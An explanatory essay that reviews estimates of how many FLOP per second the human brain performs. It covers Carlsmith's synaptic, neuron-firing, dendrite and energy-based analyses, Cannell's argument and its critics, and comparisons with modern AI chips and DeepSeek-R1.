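Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate uses 1 FLOP per synaptic event for multiplying by the weight, 40 for filtering and at least 10 for learning, a total he rounds to 50. Filtering means calculating how the receiving cell's response to a spike rises and falls over about 20 milliseconds. His figure of 1.2 × 10^15 events per second gives 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The energy-based event totals give 2 × 10^16 to 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

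The time course matters because spikes that arrive close together add up. But if many synapses on a neuron have responses that fade at the same rate, a simulation can add the responses together and calculate the fading once for all of them. This replaces most of the 40 FLOPs per event with a much smaller number of FLOPs per neuron. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise these responses fairly easily or leave them out.

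The compute needed for learning depends on the rule the brain uses, which nobody knows. A simple Hebbian rule, which changes a synapse's weight according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith estimates, very uncertainly, that this multiplies the compute by 2 to 30.

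Growing new synapses adds few FLOP/s because it happens rarely. In adult mice, 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines disappear over two weeks and a similar number form. If the 164 trillion synapses of the human neocortex turned over at that rate, about 5 million new ones would form each second. Even at a million FLOPs each, that would be only 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs per event covers Sarpeshkar's 40 for filtering and leaves a margin for processes he may have missed. He allows up to another 100 for learning, but does not add the two because the ranges are so rough. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which could make the numbers much higher because ion channels far outnumber synapses.

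### Work that continues between spikes

Multiplying synaptic events per second by FLOPs per event assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed time steps. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, however few spikes occur. Yu and colleagues estimated that neurons in the cortex average 1.2 spikes per second. At that rate, only about one update in 800 would coincide with an arriving spike.

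Most of these updates are avoidable. A program doesn't need to update a synapse that stays the same between spikes. If something at the synapse fades at a known rate, the program can store the time of the last spike and calculate the fading when the next one arrives. A large cortical simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues in 2009 updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. This shortcut works less well for learning rules that depend on what the receiving neuron does between those spikes. Carlsmith acknowledges that counting events instead of time steps greatly changes his result.

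Direct electrical junctions between neurons are harder to treat this way, because they pass signals continuously. A simulation might have to update them every millisecond. If ordinary synapses receive about one spike per second, electrical junctions would have to be about 1,000 times rarer to keep their updates from outnumbering synaptic events. Neuroscientists think they are much rarer than synapses, but Carlsmith gives no count.

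A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires, and it may have to check at every time step. The cost depends on the model:

| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (replaces negative totals with zero) | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich (two equations) | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley (separate ion currents) | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
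| Deep network fitted to a detailed neuron model | 2 × 10^7 | 1 ms | 2 × 10^21 |

The energy bound does not limit the FLOP per second needed to simulate neurons in time steps, because a silent neuron takes as many steps as an active one. At one FLOP per synaptic event, simulating all the brain's neurons with the Izhikevich model would take more FLOP per second than processing all the brain's synaptic events.

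This computation can be reduced too. Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then calculate all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar allowed 1,200 FLOPs per firing decision, but apparently only when a neuron fires. At his average of 5 spikes per second, 86 billion neurons would need about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than 1 percent of his total.

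Using one model for every neuron also overestimates the computation needed for the cerebellum, because its many granule cells have so few inputs. For the cortex's 16 billion neurons alone, the Izhikevich model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This is half the computation needed for the cortex's 4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second at one FLOP each.

Carlsmith thinks the Izhikevich model is a reasonable default and that Hodgkin-Huxley equations for every neuron would be more than enough. This is why the upper end of his range for firing decisions is also 10^17 FLOP/s.

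### How much computing dendrites do

Dendrites can combine inputs in complicated ways and produce their own spikes, but the simpler models treat them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded dendrites in rats and found that they spiked 5 to 10 times as often as the cell bodies. They suggested that these spikes might account for most of the brain's energy use. If so, the budgets described earlier leave out a large use of energy, and the brain can sustain fewer synaptic events than they imply.

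Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP, and a nonlinear operation, whose output is not proportional to its input, takes 10. A neuron without dendrites adds its inputs and applies one nonlinear operation, using 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear operation before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more branch points than inputs, so even the most elaborate one multiplies the total by only about 11.

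The calculation assumes that every input requires a FLOP at every time step. It is much less reassuring if only arriving spikes count. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second gets about one spike per millisecond, which requires 1 FLOP. If it has 100 branches that each apply a 10-FLOP operation every millisecond, the branches require 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond. A program could avoid most of these operations by updating a branch only after a spike reaches it, provided that the branch's state is easy to calculate between spikes.

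Several results suggest that a few branches are enough. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) predicted the firing of a detailed simulated neuron with a simple two-layer network, which explained 94 percent of the variation, compared with 82 percent for a one-layer network.

The main evidence for a high FLOP count comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron. They needed a seven-layer network to predict the simulated neuron's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. That network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

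Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let in more current when the membrane around them is already less negative. When the researchers removed this effect, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. They also called the size of their network an upper bound, because a smaller one might work as well.

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the simulated rat neuron that Beniaguev's team had used with a model that has fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters. If each parameter requires about two FLOPs per millisecond, the model needs about 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, a thousandth of the earlier figure. The total for the cortex's 16 billion neurons is about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, still slightly above Carlsmith's range. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (Aizenbud and colleagues, 2024) found that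 simulated human neurons were harder for a network to imitate than simulated rat neurons, which suggests that human neurons need more FLOP/s.

Even a perfect imitation of a neuron wouldn't show how much of the neuron's behaviour the brain uses. Similarly, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer even though the hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that normally needs a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

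### Physics that is cheap in a cell and expensive on a chip

Some operations need very little hardware when a physical process performs them directly. For example, two electric currents add when they meet in a wire. According to Sarpeshkar, multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 4 to 8 transistors in an analog circuit and about 3,000 in a digital one. Chemical reactions inside neurons may provide similar shortcuts. Upinder Bhalla estimated that they perform about 10^6 "computations per second" in each neuron, or 10^17 for 10^11 neurons.

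But a simulation can often skip the physics and calculate the result directly. A locust neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions appears to use the physics of its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, add and multiply. A program can do the same arithmetic in a few lines. In general, a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends, and many chemical reactions take seconds or minutes to do so. The neuroscientist Eve Marder cautioned that slow and fast processes interact in nervous systems, so a simulation may not be able to treat the slow ones separately.

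The brain's supply of 1.3 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second gives another reason to doubt very high estimates. An estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s would require each molecule to do the work of about 15 FLOPs. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would limit the brain to about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This limit covers dendrites and chemistry as well as synapses, but it depends on his judgement about what cells can do with a molecule of ATP.

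### Reasons for lower numbers

Counting every event may also overstate how much computation is needed. Groups of neurons often carry much the same information, probably because single neurons are unreliable. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) describe local networks in which about ten variables capture most of the activity of thousands of neurons. If a program could work with those variables instead, it might need far less than one FLOP per event. Carlsmith wrote that he would look into this possibility first in any further research, and he finds it plausible that less than 10^13 FLOP/s is enough.

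If half to three quarters of the spikes arriving at synapses fail to release transmitter, counting one FLOP only for each successful transmission would also cut the estimate by a factor of two to four. This excludes the computation needed to decide which arrivals fail.

Carlsmith also applied the same counting method to the V100, a 2017 Nvidia chip whose computing power is known. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assign one FLOP to each transistor at each tick and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

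This shows how far off counting parts can be, but it doesn't establish how far off it is for the brain. A synapse stores a weight and applies it, so it may be closer to a whole multiplication circuit than to a transistor. A model at the wrong level can also be too simple to perform the task.

As a check, Carlsmith started from image recognition, which computers can already do. An efficient network needs about 10^9 FLOPs per image, and people recognise about ten images per second, which makes 10^10 FLOP/s. He supposed that this task takes up 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity and that matching people fully would take 100 times as many FLOPs. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He says he made up the two adjustments, so the agreement with his range is weak support for it.

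He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the tasks the brain performs, and he puts the chance that they need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10 percent.

### Does energy use track computation?

Carlsmith also uses energy to estimate how much computation goes into learning. If ordinary signalling takes more than half of the cortex's energy, then learning and everything else take less than half, which suggests that learning less than doubles the computation. He gets more than half by adding three shares of Lennie's energy budget: 28 percent for the resting potentials of neurons, 13 percent for pumping back the ions that spikes move, and 13 percent for spikes themselves.

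This almost certainly counts the same 13 percent twice, because nearly all the energy of a spike in Lennie's budget goes to pumping ions. At his firing rate, the rest of the spike's energy comes to about 1 percent of the cortex's total, far too little to be a second 13 percent. AI Impacts used the same table and estimated that spikes and resting potentials together use about 40 percent, which is consistent with 28 plus 13.

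With the repeated share removed, signalling takes 41 percent of the energy, so learning and everything else could raise the total to at most 2.4 times the amount for signalling, instead of a little under twice. This correction is small compared with the range of 1 to 100 FLOPs per event. In newer budgets, spikes and synapses alone take about 70 percent of the energy, which lowers the limit to 1.4 times.

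The assumption that computation is proportional to energy is a bigger problem. A process that uses little energy can still take many FLOPs to simulate. Levy and Calvert, for example, assign only 0.1 of their 3.6 watts to computation. The assumption also fails when comparing brains with chips. A V100 uses about 3 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP, roughly 400 times the energy of a synaptic event.

Energy use is more informative about which cells do most of the processing. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. If non-neuronal cells did most of the brain's computing, they would be far more energy-efficient at it than neurons, and it would be odd for the brain to devote so much energy to neurons.

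### Cannell's one operation and his critics

In his essay on brain efficiency, Jacob Cannell argues for a conversion close to the simplest one. He equates a synaptic event with reading a weight from memory, performing one low-precision multiplication and addition, and storing an updated weight. He therefore estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 such operations per second.

Cannell bases this partly on the success of artificial networks, which work with the same few operations. He also estimates that a digital circuit would need at least 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do everything a synapse does. Including wiring, the circuit would use at least about 10^5 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10^-14 joules, per event. The corrected energy per arrival in the human cortex is about half of that. If Cannell's minimum is roughly right, a synapse can't be doing much more than one such operation,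 and the brain is close to the practical limit of efficiency.

Critics doubted the minimum because a single synaptic event involves thousands of transmitter molecules and many more ions, all of which the cell has to pump back. They saw no reason one multiplication should need so many. Cannell replied that an analog device needs many charge carriers to keep noise low, and that a synapse also has to store its weight and learn.

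They also questioned whether the operations are equivalent. A chip can multiply any two numbers a programmer gives it, while a synapse performs one noisy operation that resembles multiplication over a limited range of inputs. Engineers can often remove many units from an artificial network without changing what it does, and the same may be true of the brain. Cannell answered that a badly written program also wastes much of a chip's capacity, yet people still rate the chip by the full number of FLOP it can perform per second.

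That is a fair way to compare hardware, but it doesn't show how many FLOPs a program needs to do the brain's work, which is what AI forecasters want to know. The critics have the better case there, since a program could use a different method altogether.

Cannell's comparison is more useful for what it shows about memory. An AI chip can perform about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it takes to fetch one weight from its main memory, so it reaches full speed only by using each weight for many inputs at once. A synapse stores its weight where it is used, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip would use about a kilowatt to fetch 10^14 weights per second, not counting the power needed for arithmetic.

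### From communication to FLOP/s

AI Impacts compared its estimate of the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS) with supercomputers' scores on the TEPS test, in which a computer searches a large network. This avoided choosing a number of FLOPs per event. AI Impacts argued that communication is easier to estimate than computation because spikes carry most long-distance signals in the brain.

The eight supercomputers it examined had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second. Multiplying its estimate of 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 events per second by this ratio gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. This counts each event as 500 to 600 FLOPs, at least five times Carlsmith's upper figure for synaptic transmission.

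The ratio is based on how engineers built those particular machines, not on any property of neurons. It has also changed over time, as Christiano pointed out, because newer processors do more arithmetic for each byte they move. Each point in the test networks has 32 links on average, whereas AI Impacts estimates 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron. The test networks' links are also random, whereas many of the brain's connections are probably local, which would make them easier for a computer to follow.

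Christiano's own comparison of communication gave a much lower result. He estimated how many bytes per second neurons send over short and long distances and compared this with a V100. The table adds power and memory, with one byte per synapse. The last column scales the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s in proportion:

| Quantity compared | V100 | Brain | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication (bytes per second) | 3 × 10^11 | 10^9 | 3 × 10^11 |
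| Power (watts) | 300 | 20 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance communication (bytes per second) | 10^12 | 10^11 | 10^13 |
| Memory (bytes) | 3 × 10^10 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

The results differ by a factor of up to ten million. Brains and chips have these resources in such different proportions that a chip matching the brain on one may be far from matching it on the others.

### Chips and AI systems of 2025 and 2026

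Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, performs about 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At one operation per event, that is enough for 6 to 11 times the whole brain's synaptic events. But the chip has only about 190 gigabytes of memory, so storing one byte for each of the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses would take nearly 900 chips. Each chip can read about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so reading one byte for each synaptic event would take 50 to 90 chips. Carlsmith's figures assume enough memory and communication to keep the arithmetic units busy, but for a brain simulation these are harder to supply than the arithmetic.

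AI systems do not have to simulate a brain, however. DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. At two FLOPs per parameter, writing 50 tokens per second takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than half the low end of Carlsmith's range. Yet its developer, DeepSeek, reported that the model did better than 96 percent of human contestants in online programming competitions.

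Carlsmith's 2020 examples of what the brain can do included solving a complex software problem within an hour and earning a perfect score on the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. AI systems in 2026 can do this kind of work. The companies with the strongest systems do not publish how many FLOPs they use, so outsiders can't check how the systems compare with 10^15 FLOP/s.

DeepSeek-R1's ability to run on little computation also depends on a large amount of computation during training. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six FLOPs per parameter for each token, that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would need about a century to do that many, and the finished model, writing 50 tokens per second, would need about 28,000 years.
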